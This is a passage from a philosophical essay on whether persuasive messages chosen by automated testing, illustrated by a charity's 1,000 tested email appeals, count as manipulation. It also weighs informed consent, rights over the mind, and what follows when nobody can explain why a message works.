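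On this view, some advertising is not manipulative. Klenk says a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine need not care about its readers to avoid manipulating them, because what matters is why she chose this way of influencing them. But if she tested ten accurate posters and kept the one that sold the most medicine, it's hard to see how she could still avoid manipulating them.

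The agency could try to satisfy Klenk by first discarding any leaflet that readers understood less well than the current one, and then choosing among the rest by bookings. Klenk says that what matters is whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice. Here that aim determines which leaflets remain but not which one is chosen, so the definition gives no clear answer. The two stages also wouldn't remove all the risk, because a leaflet can be both very clear and needlessly frightening. Even accurate information can steer people through what it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that nutrition labels may be manipulative because someone selected which facts to print.

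Pepp and colleagues hold that a leaflet is manipulative only if its influence is also bad, so they don't have to condemn every tested leaflet. But they can't clear any particular leaflet until somebody finds out how it works. The agency can apply the indifference view at once, but nearly every tested leaflet, including its own, would then count as manipulative.

### Good reasons found by accident

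A search that ignores whether a message gives people good reasons may still pick one that gives excellent reasons, if that message happens to work best. Klenk recalls Gorin's example of a politician who argues well only to win votes, and imagines a trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed, and so would switch to good arguments at once. Klenk thinks the trickster would still be acting manipulatively, because he would care only about what works.

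The view is least convincing when it implies that giving someone good reasons can be manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines someone who can influence the supremely logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs, and thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him. But if every reader of the charity message were like Spock, a new wording could raise donations only by giving readers better reasons. It would be odd to call that manipulation merely because the charity chose the wording by counting donations.

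Spock isn't manipulated under Klenk's own conditions either. According to the manuscript, an influencer avoids manipulation only if the chosen method reveals reasons and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. A proof that convinces Spock meets both conditions. It reveals reasons, and a proof that revealed none wouldn't have worked on him, so even a completely indifferent influencer would have chosen a different method.

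The same reasoning applies to real donors. If the charity message works by making the need clear, then a version that didn't make it clear would have scored about 5%, and the search would have picked something else. By the manuscript's conditions, the message is therefore manipulation only if it works in some other way, and nobody knows whether it does. Klenk's later definition does settle the question, because it concerns the purpose that explains the choice. But it classifies the message the same way for readers like Spock as for readers who are easily swayed by guilt. It seems more accurate to say that a search that ignores reasons risks finding manipulative messages, and that the size of the risk depends on how readers respond.

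### When nobody knows the history

Both accounts require knowing why someone or something chose the influence, and that information can be missing. The charity might have bought its wording from a consultant who kept no records. Or fundraisers might have copied a phrase from one another for decades, without keeping track, because letters containing it did well. The phrase would then have been selected for its effect, much like the cricket's song, but nobody could prove it.

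This kind of ignorance is easier to prevent than ignorance of the donors' minds, because the record-keeping rules that Gervais and Nay recommend would establish what the search was scoring. A company could still destroy its records or never keep any, so an account based on history works best where the law requires companies to keep records.

Without records, the charity could still reconstruct part of the history if it had kept the 1,000 versions, by scoring each one for donations and understanding. Wording that came first for donations and 700th for understanding is very unlikely to have been chosen for its clarity. But if the wording came first for both, as it did when Hearth ran its own search, the charity couldn't tell from the scores which of the two someone had been looking for.

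## Whether people can consent to influence that no one can explain

The charity could try to prevent complaints by asking permission. Suppose its sign-up form has a box next to the sentence "We test many versions of our appeals and send whichever raises the most money, even if we don't know why it works." A woman ticks the box and later receives the message. If she complains that it manipulated her, the staff can answer that she agreed to it. She might reply that she can't have agreed to something nobody understands.

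### What people have to understand

Consent is valid if it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The woman's reply amounts to this argument:

1. People can validly consent to something only if they understand what it is.
2. Nobody understands how the charity message works.
3. Therefore, nobody can validly consent to receiving it.

The conclusion follows only if understanding what something is includes understanding how it works, and medicine suggests that it doesn't. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how these drugs make people unconscious. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without settling how it steadies mood. If the argument were sound, no patient would ever have validly consented to either. Patients' need for treatment doesn't seem to explain why we accept their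 consent, because people also have general anesthetics for cosmetic surgery they could do without, and hardly anyone thinks that their surgeons operate without valid consent.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, argue that a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes a treatment, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. They say her doctor should tell her what patients usually consider important to such a decision, what he considers important himself and what he recommends. He should also explain why he is asking for her consent and what it would authorize.

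Courts have also come to focus on what matters to patients. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a diabetic woman whose doctor hadn't warned her of a serious risk of vaginal birth. It held that doctors must disclose any reasonable alternatives and any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. Neither standard separately requires an explanation of how a treatment works.

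Some patients do care how a treatment works, though. A woman who thinks it wrong to destroy an embryo may want to know whether a contraceptive prevents fertilization or stops a fertilized egg from implanting. Researchers have disagreed about this for some contraceptives. Her doctor can describe both possibilities and admit that he doesn't know which is right, and she can then decide whether to accept the risk. A donor might welcome an appeal that works through clear writing but object to one that works through guilt. If the charity tells her that its appeal could work either way, she can take that into account.

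### What the charity could disclose

Doctors can ask for consent to a treatment they can't explain because trials and long experience have shown what it does. The charity has much less to tell people:

| | Lithium | The charity message |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent mania and depression | To raise donations |
| Likely effect | Doctors know it from trials | Giving rises from 5% to 9% |
| Risks | Doctors know many of them, including thyroid and kidney problems and poisoning at too high a dose | The charity hasn't measured them |
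| Alternatives | Other drugs | The old request, or no email |
| Mechanism | Researchers disagree | Nobody knows |

The biggest gap is in the row for risks. Medical researchers record side effects as well as benefits, but the charity's test recorded only who gave. A survey asking donors whether they endorse their gifts would help fill this gap. If its results matched the invented ones above, the charity could tell new subscribers that for every 100 people who receive the new wording, about three more make a gift they endorse and about one more makes a gift they don't. Many people could make a sensible decision on that basis.

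An explanation would still help, because it lets people foresee risks that nobody has tested for. Doctors who know that aspirin interferes with clotting can warn a patient about taking it before surgery, even if no trial included anyone like her. Without one, the charity would have to discover by testing that its message leads, say, recently bereaved people to give more than they can afford. Its subscribers can consent to a risk it has measured, or to one it admits it hasn't measured. But a general statement that the message is safe wouldn't give a bereaved subscriber the information she needs.

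The two also differ in purpose. Patients take lithium for their own benefit, while the charity wants money for other people. This gives subscribers less reason to agree, but it doesn't make their agreement invalid, since blood donors validly consent to a needle that does them no good.

### Influence on the judgment that reviews it

Patients are clear-headed when they decide whether to have an anesthetic, and the drug has usually worn off by the time they look back on the decision. But the charity message may affect the judgment a reader would use to decide whether she minds receiving it. This difference is serious, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the message, since a well-understood drug that made people like taking it would raise the same problem.

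Lithium is a closer comparison. When a patient who has taken it for years decides whether to keep taking it, she does so in a state of mind that lithium helped produce. Psychiatrists don't conclude from this that she can't consent. They can consider what she wanted before she started and ask her family how she is doing. Both give them evidence that doesn't depend on her present mood.

A single email probably raises a smaller problem than lithium, because its effect on a reader may be over by the next day. She can then ask for her money back or unsubscribe. But someone who receives a tested appeal every week for five years may never get to consider the charity without being influenced by the appeals.

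The search could also weaken this protection without anyone intending it. Suppose the charity doesn't want to annoy its supporters, so it lowers a message's score whenever someone unsubscribes. The program will then favor wording that keeps people subscribed, whether because they enjoy it or because it makes leaving feel like abandoning the homeless. A low unsubscribe rate is therefore much weaker evidence that subscribers are content.

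The same applies to the box on the sign-up form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that conditions for informed consent often include a requirement that nobody obtained it by manipulation. Choosing the box by testing which version most people tick would therefore undermine it, just as testing would undermine the information pack for donors. The charity can avoid this by having someone outside the fundraising team write the box and the unsubscribe link, and by leaving both out of the search. (Whether accepting a website's terms of service amounts to consent is a further question.)

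### Permission in advance

The woman who ticked the box agreed to a kind of influence, but not to any particular message. People often give this sort of consent. Theatergoers expect a play to affect their emotions without knowing how, and volunteers in a blinded drug trial agree not to know whether each pill is the drug or a placebo. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, describes someone who agrees, while competent, that a doctor may restrain and sedate him if he becomes delirious. He can't consent once he is delirious, but his earlier consent still seems to count.

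People may even be able to consent to manipulation in advance. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Tonya, a woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. If she had asked the friend beforehand to do whatever it took, it would be hard for her to complain later.

But permission in advance has limits. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, points out that letting someone into your house doesn't give him permission to destroy your property. Similarly, a subscriber who agrees to tested appeals hasn't agreed to one that makes her resent her family. Unlike a homeowner who finds a broken door, though, the charity can't see whether its message is doing something the subscriber never agreed to, so it would do better to ask for permission in terms of results it can measure. For example, it could promise to withdraw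 any message that leads more than one recipient in 100 to make a gift they would later reject.

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything, as when a cafeteria puts salad at eye level. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), Luc Bovens distinguishes openness about the type of nudge from openness about each instance. If a government announced that some television programs would contain subliminal messages, viewers would know about the type but couldn't spot an instance. Bovens thinks such an announcement isn't enough, because a watchful person should at least in principle be able to identify each instance.

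The sign-up box provides openness about the type, and a label on each email would provide some about the instance. A customer who notices the salad can reach past it for the cake, but the reader of a labeled email knows only that something in it makes people more likely to give. She doesn't know what that something is, so she can't disregard it and respond to the rest. She can only wait or decide not to read the email.

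Before each message, the charity could send a plain note offering a choice between its standard appeal and one that raises giving from 5% to 9% for unknown reasons. Subscribers would then decide before the message could affect them. But people who receive many such notes will soon agree without reading them, as they do with cookie banners. For a small donation, it seems reasonable to ask once, tell people about any new risks and make it easy to stop.

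### Approval afterwards

Approval afterward is much weaker evidence. In Douglas's central example, you think your housemate Lucien is gloomy, but he refuses to see a counselor. While he sleeps, you attach electrodes to his head and stimulate his brain, which lifts his mood for a week. He might well thank you during that week, but his gratitude may be due to the stimulation. If he still approved after the week was over, that would be better evidence that he didn't mind. Even then, he would only be forgiving you for acting without his permission.

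The charity can check whether its message makes people approve of how it was chosen, again without knowing how the message works. It could wait a month, then ask everyone who received either request, including people who gave nothing, whether they think it acceptable for charities to send appeals chosen this way. Since the charity assigned the requests at random, the two groups should give similar answers unless the message affects approval. If 70% of those who received the message approved and only 50% of the others did, the message must have caused some of the approval, perhaps because people who have given money like to think well of how they came to give it. The charity should then rely on the lower figure.

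### Whether the charity needs permission

So far we have assumed that the charity needs people's consent. But Douglas observes that you can change a stranger's state of mind by complimenting his clothes, without giving him a chance to refuse. You don't wrong him. Douglas concludes that a right to refuse something always depends on a deeper right against it. Doctors need consent because patients have rights over their bodies. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) quotes a textbook on English law, according to which a professional who touches a patient needs a defense to act lawfully. The charity doesn't touch anyone, so the woman has to say which right its message infringes.

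Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation, like any influence on someone's practical reasoning, is wrong only when and because it infringes another right against interference. Parmer quotes this "Reductive View" from Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023). Gibert supports it with cases in which someone makes another person reason worse but seems to do nothing wrong. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that the opponent will take bad risks. By contrast, it is wrong to bring up a man's shameful past so that he will negotiate badly, and Parmer suggests that this is because it violates his privacy.

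Gibert's view would make the charity's position easier to assess, because many rights don't depend on how a message works. The charity sent everyone the same true statements, so it didn't lie to anyone or use their secrets, and it didn't threaten anyone. It might still have misled people. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Molly wants to date Tom herself and hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. According to Gibert, this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. If a survey showed that the charity's message left many readers believing the shelter was about to close, those readers could appeal to the same right, although the charity, unlike Molly, wasn't hoping for the mistake.

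Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of these rights and so can name a new one whenever a case requires it. If there is a right not to be misled, it is hard to see why there isn't also a right not to be manipulated. Parmer also doubts that the sporting and business cases are as innocent as Gibert thinks, since rugby referees penalize players for faking injuries. Even if taunting is permissible in basketball, that may be because players accept it by joining the game, just as boxers accept punches even though punching people is wrong in general.

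This last point seems right. If people have to join a game before others may manipulate them, then the box on the charity's sign-up form matters. But Gibert's critics still have to explain what manipulation does to people that deception, threats and breaches of privacy don't. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no such feature, such as exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation.

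Massimo Renzo, who has also criticized Gibert's view, does explain why manipulation is wrong. According to the encyclopedia's entry, he thinks that manipulators take over a person's ability to act on reasons and turn it against itself to serve their own ends. This wrongs the person even if the manipulator's end is her happiness, because he still imposes it on her. Renzo's account explains why people feel used, which a list of other rights may not. But it applies only to intentional interference, so it doesn't cover the charity's staff. He and Gibert disagree about why manipulation is wrong, but on either view the woman has little to complain about unless the message misled her.

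### Rights over the mind

Some philosophers and lawyers propose rights that might give her a better one. Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and the encyclopedia reports that he thinks an approximate definition is enough for this. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he objects to manipulation because it insults people's dignity and displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes it as influence that doesn't respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". A regulator could apply that description to the charity without explaining why the message works, for instance by checking whether the extra donations persist after a day's delay. But *Enslaving Minds* points out that manipulation can sometimes be justified, so the right would have to allow exceptions, unlike the right to freedom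 of thought, which human rights law is usually thought to protect absolutely.

Douglas defends a right against interference with the mind, which he separates from any right against manipulation. Some writers surveyed in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* treat mental integrity as a right to control one's own mind. Douglas tests this idea by changing Lucien's story. If a brain tumor had fixed Lucien's mood, he would have no control over it to lose, but it would still seem wrong to stimulate his brain. Stimulating it would also seem wrong if a barista had already caused his gloom by drugging his coffee, which suggests that the wrong does not lie in making his mood the product of someone else's interference.

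In another version, the barista's drug makes Lucien gloomy only in dreams he never remembers, so brightening them has no effect on his reasoning or goals. Douglas thinks you would still wrong him by brightening them, and in a different way than if you had altered his brain without affecting his mind. A right over the mind itself would explain the difference. The argument depends heavily on this case, and someone who objects only to the electrodes won't find it convincing.

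In the 2024 article, Douglas commits himself only to the claim that changing someone's mental states by purely physical means, without any mental process in between, is interference. An email doesn't do that, because reading it is a mental process. But he also considers playing Lucien a buzzing sound in his sleep that he unconsciously associates with good news. This seems like interference too, even though it works through a mental process. It is hard to count the sound as interference without also counting the perfume a woman wears on a date, which may attract her companion without giving him any reason to be attracted.

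Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, proposes that the right covers some actions that change mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for and against the change. His examples include subliminal images and the loot boxes that keep people playing computer games. The charity message belongs with these if it works through undue guilt, but not if it works through clear writing. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broader right against all nonrational influence, including advertising that gives no reasons. Applying that right to the charity also requires knowing how the message works.

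| Proposed right | What would infringe it | The charity message |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be misled (Gibert) | Misleading someone, even with true statements | Testable by asking readers what they believe |
| Against manipulation (Sunstein) | Certain forms of manipulation, which the law would have to specify | Partly testable, depending on the definition |
| Against mental interference (Douglas 2024) | At least, a nontrivial change to mental states by purely physical means | Doesn't meet this condition |
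| Against mental interference (Douglas 2026) | A significant change through some processes insensitive to reasons | Unknown, and perhaps too minor |
| To mental autonomy | Nonrational influence | Unknown |

The charity message may be too minor to fall under Douglas's right, which protects people from significant changes, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about the book, Douglas suggests that an interference may be more serious if it affects a more important mental state. A state can be important because much of a person's thinking depends on it or because she values it highly. Deciding to give $20 is rarely important in either way. But Douglas is unsure whether later effects should count, such as a passion for model trains that someone develops after you secretly improve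 his mood. If they do, a message that left people feeling guilty about every small pleasure would be much more serious, even if their gifts were small.

Another proposal makes the mechanism less important. An abstract in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) defends a right to mental integrity that allows influence if either consent or morally authoritative social conventions authorize it. Its author agrees with Gibert that damaging someone's reasoning isn't always wrong, but thinks some sales tactics are wrong only because they infringe this right. People expect charities to make emotional appeals, and most accept this. It is less clear that they accept appeals that a program picks for reasons nobody knows, since many have never heard of the practice.

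If nobody can tell whether a message infringes a right, asking for consent is a sensible precaution. The woman can agree to receive the message whether it works through clear writing or through guilt, as long as she knows that either is possible. The charity has a reason to ask her because nobody knows how the message works, and that ignorance doesn't make her answer invalid.

### Whether people would want to refuse

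The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that someone who values her autonomy could still agree to a message that might manipulate her. According to the encyclopedia's entry, Buss thinks the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Manipulators usually depend on their targets to make their own choices, so they don't take those choices away. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of behavior we could call manipulative.

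Defenders of autonomy can answer that false beliefs make a person less able to achieve what she has chosen to pursue, even if she makes every choice herself. One example is a donor who wrongly thinks her $20 will keep a shelter open. They can also say that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept isn't the wrongful kind, but then they concede that people can reasonably agree to some manipulation.

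But that doesn't mean the charity can skip asking. Lovers usually influence each other and have time to learn each other's habits, whereas the charity has tested its message on thousands of people and the reader sees it once. People also differ in what they would accept. Someone who has meant to give for years but keeps putting it off might choose the charity's most effective appeal, much as people hire trainers to bully them into exercising. Someone who is behind on her rent might prefer the old request, and the sign-up form could offer both.

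## Whether lack of explanation alone makes influence illegitimate

Suppose the charity message didn't mislead a donor, and a month later she still endorses her gift. She may still object that the charity influenced her in a way nobody can explain. She could mean that influencing people this way is wrong in itself. She could mean that the missing explanation is a sign of some other wrong, such as playing on undue guilt. Or she could mean that a charity that doesn't know why its message works should be more careful with it. The charity could accept that it owes its readers extra care and still deny that it has wronged anyone.

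### An explanation that nobody can give

People with power over others often owe them an explanation. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) holds that power is legitimate if the people subject to it can recognize that it is exercised rightfully, and that their ability to do so depends partly on getting reasons they can understand. Abiri summarizes the philosopher Seth Lazar as arguing that algorithmic systems already shape what we may know and have, so those who deploy them owe the public enough reasons to judge whether they are governing legitimately. Abiri adds that accuracy can't make up for opacity. By analogy, the charity couldn't defend its message by showing that most donors endorse their gifts.

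The charity can't excuse itself by saying that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, because even if it can't explain why its new request works, it can go back to the old one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque only to users without the right skills from systems that no human, including the developers, can understand. A bank that refuses loans on the advice of the second kind of system can't explain its refusals, but it can stop using the system.

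A better answer is that the donor and the rejected borrower need explanations of different things. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes decisions that the people affected often can't trace, such as giving an organ to another patient. Someone else made that decision, and the patient who was passed over needs to know why in order to contest it. The charity's donor made her own decision. The charity sent her this message because it brought in more donations than the other 999 versions, and that fully explains the charity's choice. The charity can't tell her why she gave, but it is far from obvious that other people owe us explanations of our own choices.

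A government would owe people more than the charity does, but it still might not have to explain the mechanism. Schmidt (2017) argues in *The Power to Nudge* that suitable transparency and democratic control can prevent officials from using nudges to impose their will on citizens. Suppose a tax office tests 1,000 reminder letters and sends the one that gets the most people to pay. Voters can know about the testing and decide what it should aim for, even if nobody knows why the winning letter works.

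### Resisting what nobody can describe

The donor could say instead that an explanation would protect her, because people can't resist or correct for an influence that nobody can describe. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, the behavioral scientist Pelle Hansen calls a nudge non-transparent if people can't work out who is behind it, what it is intended to do or what means it uses. The charity's readers know who sent the message and why, but not how it works.

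In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas challenge the idea that a nudge must be transparent to be easy to resist. A man who always overspends in a certain shop can stay away from it without knowing whether the lighting or the smell is to blame. Similarly, readers can delete the charity's emails, or decide each January how much they will give that year. Understanding an influence also doesn't guarantee that people can resist it, as with the mother's guilt trip in Cohen's example.

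Correcting for an influence is harder than resisting it. Someone who knows that her bathroom scale reads two pounds too high can subtract two pounds without knowing what is wrong with it. The charity can tell readers that the new wording raises giving by 4 percentage points on average, but no reader can work out from that average how much the wording moved her. Knowing the mechanism would only partly remove this disadvantage. A reader who learned that the message works through guilt would still have to decide how much of her guilt was undue.

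### Charm, music and good teaching

Lack of explanation alone doesn't make influence illegitimate, because people often influence one another innocently without being able to explain how. Charming people often can't say what makes them charming. A gifted teacher senses that her class is lost and switches to another example, without knowing what she noticed or why the new example works. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, mentions smiling at a clerk and giving a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, depending on how the speaker says it. Cohen uses such cases to show that influence can bypass reason without being manipulative, but they are also examples of innocent influence that people can't always explain.

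The same piece of music can be innocent in one place and suspect in another. People go to a concert hoping that the slow movement will move them, and nobody can fully explain why it does. Gorin counts background music chosen for its known effect on someone as a manipulative means of influence, because it doesn't reliably track reasons. Suppose a shop plays the same slow movement because it makes customers buy more expensive wine. Many people would object to this but not to the concert. The lack of an explanation can't be what makes the shop worse, since it is the same in both places. The difference is that the customers, unlike the concertgoers, didn't come to be moved by music.

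Good arguments also work through brain processes that nobody fully understands. No neuroscientist can trace how a student's brain follows a proof, but teachers don't wrong students by proving things to them. John Doris thinks that our agency is defeated when processes we wouldn't endorse cause our behavior. In *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*, Levy (2018) replies that these processes are what enable us to respond to reasons. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy adds that well-designed nudges present reasons to mechanisms suited to respond to them. If so, the charity's readers might be responding to a good reason that nobody can put into words. But nobody designed the charity message to present reasons well, so Levy's argument doesn't show that its readers are responding to one.

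### Missing reasons and missing mechanisms

Someone who thinks unexplained influence is wrong in itself could narrow the claim to influence without a reason-level explanation. The narrower claim no longer covers the proof, since the student accepts the conclusion because it follows from the premises, regardless of what her neurons are doing. But it still covers charm and music, which often have no reason-level explanation.

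The narrower claim also fails to separate an explanation that nobody has found from one that doesn't exist. Suppose psychologists later discover why the charity message works. If it makes the need easier to grasp, we would say that donors had been responding to a good reason all along, not that the discovery made the message acceptable. If it works through undue guilt, we would say that donors had been exploited from the start, and explaining the message would make it no better. Likewise, a surgeon who exploits the framing effect can't excuse himself by pointing out that psychologists know about it. So if the message wronged donors, it did so because of how it works, not because nobody knew how it works.

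The claim is more plausible for people whose job requires them to base decisions on reasons they state. Suppose a company's lawyers find by testing that judges favor a certain phrasing, and nobody knows why. A judge who rules for the company because of that phrasing can't write an honest opinion explaining her ruling, even if the phrasing drew her attention to a sound point. The losing side can complain about this because it is entitled to such an opinion. The donor can't make the same complaint, since nobody is entitled to a written justification of a $20 donation.

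### What the experts' failure suggests

Even if the missing explanation wrongs nobody, it could be a warning sign. Experts can read the same message as the donors, so if it works by giving people a good reason, we might expect experts to find that reason. How much we can learn from their failure depends on how often experts fail to explain influences that work through reasons, compared with influences that don't.

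Suppose 100 influences work through reasons and 100 don't, and experts look for a reason-level explanation of each. They fail to find one for 10 of the influences that work through reasons and 60 of those that don't. For the other 40 that don't, they find an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. Of the 70 influences they fail to explain, 60, or about 86%, don't work through reasons. But if experts also fail to explain 50 of the influences that work through reasons, rather than 10, that share falls to 60 out of 110, or about 55%, which is barely higher than the 50% we started with.

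The results also depend on the starting share of influences that don't work through reasons. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds that an influence doesn't work through reasons by the ratio of the two failure rates, which is 6 in the first calculation and 1.2 in the second. If that share is only one in five, the results fall to 60% and 23%.

The experts' failure with the charity message goes further than this, because they haven't found a psychological mechanism such as guilt or framing either. Suppose they can identify a mechanism of this kind for 40 of the 60 influences in which they find no reason. Then only 20 remain completely unexplained, along with the 10 that work through reasons but that nobody can explain:

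| | Unexplained, works through reasons | Unexplained, doesn't work through reasons | Probability that it doesn't work through reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rarely miss a reason | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| Experts often miss a reason | 50 | 60 | 55% |
| Experts rarely miss a reason and find no psychological mechanism either | 10 | 20 | 67% |

With these numbers, finding no explanation of any kind for the message's influence is less suspicious than knowing only that no reason was found. Psychologists know many ways of exploiting people, and their failure to recognize any of these in the message counts slightly in its favor.

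These rates are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would need influences they had already explained, for example through experiments like the guilt warning. They could give experts the messages without the results and count how often the experts failed to explain them. But because somebody had already explained these influences, experts would probably do better on them than on those a search turns up. Researchers could instead make their own test cases by adding an important fact to some messages and an irrelevant feature to others, then keeping the messages that raise donations. But experts might find these additions unrealistically easy to spot. The rates would also depend on whether the experts spent an afternoon or a year on each message.

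For the charity message, a high rate of missed reasons seems more realistic than a low one. The old and new requests give the same reasons for donating, so if the new one works through reasons, it must make them clearer or more vivid. Even good editors often can't say why one paragraph is clearer than another. It is also crude to divide influences into those that work through reasons and those that don't. Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that rational persuasion and other influence are often two aspects of the same thing. The experts' failure to explain the message therefore gives the charity a reason to check on its donors, but it is weak evidence that the message is manipulative.

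### Who has to find out

Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), call opacity an "aggravating factor", meaning that it can make manipulation more effective, more harmful, or harder to avoid or contest. They don't think opacity proves that a technology is manipulative, since a robot that cares for people with dementia may do its job better if it is somewhat opaque. They also consider the organization behind the technology, including its business model and how it responds to complaints. They would worry less about an opaque app from a privacy-minded nonprofit than about one from Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters.

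But the charity's good intentions don't show how its message affects people. A reader can't easily find out, because she saw only one version. The charity has the records, can survey its donors and receives the money, so it should have to show that the message does little harm, without having to explain why it works.

The burden grows with the number of recipients. In the invented survey described earlier, the new wording led one extra recipient in 100 to make a gift they would reject. That is 10 people if the charity emails 1,000, and 10,000 if it emails a million. A survey that can detect the problem costs about the same either way, so a charity with a million recipients has much less excuse for skipping it. It may also have to look for rarer harms. If none of 10,000 test recipients gave more than they could afford, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence,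 or 300 people in a million. The charity could send the message in stages and check for such cases before each increase.

When a message could do serious harm, the sender needs good evidence that it is safe before sending it. The charity can refund a $20 gift, so it can reasonably send the message first and measure regret afterward. But nobody should test 1,000 messages to see which ones persuade patients to stop taking their heart medication, because the test could kill people. An explanation of why a message works might be the only way to get evidence of its safety beforehand.

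Small effects add up when they are repeated. A subscriber who receives a weekly appeal for five years gets 260 of them. If each were as effective as the charity message, the average subscriber would make 2.6 extra gifts that she would reject. Over the years, she might also grow resentful or get used to giving whenever an email made her uneasy. To find out, the charity would have to follow some subscribers for years and compare them with others who received only the old request.

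People can reasonably want safeguards even when an influence has an explanation. Sunstein describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Those who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer negative posts themselves. The researchers explained this as emotions spreading from one person to another. The explanation didn't reassure the public, because the experiment showed that a platform could deliberately change its users' feelings.

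### When some unexplained influence is unavoidable

The charity could reply that every message, including its old request, has effects that nobody can explain. Defenders of nudging make a similar argument. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy recalls that he once thought we might as well nudge people, because "there is no alternative to manipulating people". He now rejects that view because he no longer thinks that nudges have to bypass people's agency.

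The charity's reply shows that unexplained influence can't be wrong in itself, since otherwise sending any appeal would be wrong. But that doesn't entitle the charity to select whichever effect it likes, just as the crowding in the subway car doesn't excuse the man who bumps a rival job candidate out of the door. Hansen and Jespersen make a related point in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013), arguing that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives.

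Everyone understands how a shove works, but the man would be no less responsible if nobody did. Suppose he has noticed that whenever he hums a certain tune, the people next to him get off at the next stop, and nobody knows why. If he hums it beside his rival, he is as much to blame as if he had shoved him. The charity is likewise responsible for choosing its wording, even though nobody can explain the effect. But the man knows that missing the interview will hurt his rival, while the charity doesn't know whether its message hurts anyone, so the subway example doesn't show that the charity chose wrongly.

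### Operating a person like a machine

The man who hums treats his rival like a device with a hidden switch. Cohen thinks that this image is central to the idea of manipulation. We call influence manipulation, on this view, when we see it as operating a person like a machine, which Cohen calls mechanification. No definition captures every case, because manipulation is a cluster concept. Cohen lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case of manipulation. The charity message meets some of them:

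| Cohen's criterion | The charity message |
|---|---|
| Kind of intention | The staff vary the wording and watch the giving rate, much as they might tune a machine |
| Intensity of intention | Fairly high, since they tested 1,000 versions |
| Getting into the target's head | The staff don't know what goes on there |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | Unknown |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Unknown |
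| Nontransparency | The aim is open, but the mechanism isn't |
| Effect on the target | Mixed, if some donors would reject their gifts |
| Acting for the influencer's own sake | Partly, though the money helps homeless people |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | No |
| Low expectation of influence | Readers expect an appeal, but perhaps not a search |

An explanation would fill in the two unknown rows and make the message more transparent, but it would leave most of the other rows unchanged. It also wouldn't necessarily make the influence look less mechanical, since Iago understands Othello very well and still operates him like a machine.

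Cohen's view fits the variety of things people call manipulation, but it makes the verdict depend on how we perceive the influence, which can depend on who describes it. "A program tested 1,000 versions on people" sounds more like operating a machine than "we kept rewriting until we found words that worked", though both could describe the same search. Cohen can accept some such disagreement because the verdict matters less on this view. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation need not be disrespectful and that politeness often requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad.

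### Doing without an exact definition

Anne Barnhill, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, suggests that instead of trying to decide whether an influence counts as manipulation, we ask which feature of it led people to call it manipulative and whether that feature is a problem. She worries that philosophers who apply a neat definition will ignore harmful influence that falls outside it. One of her examples is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which recorded the issues that persuadable voters cared about most and sent them information about his positions on those issues. Different accounts of manipulation may classify this differently. Under Barnhill's approach, we would ask directly how much of a candidate's platform voters should consider.

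Sunstein also doubts that one definition can cover every case, and his own are meant to capture only some important cases. A law against manipulation can't be as flexible as Barnhill's approach, because companies need to know in advance what it forbids. But legislators could regulate particular features without defining manipulation. For example, they could require anyone who sends more than 100,000 people a message chosen by automated search to survey a random sample of recipients and publish the results. The charity could comply without knowing why its message works, and no court would have to decide whether the message was manipulative.

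## What experiments show about influence found by optimization

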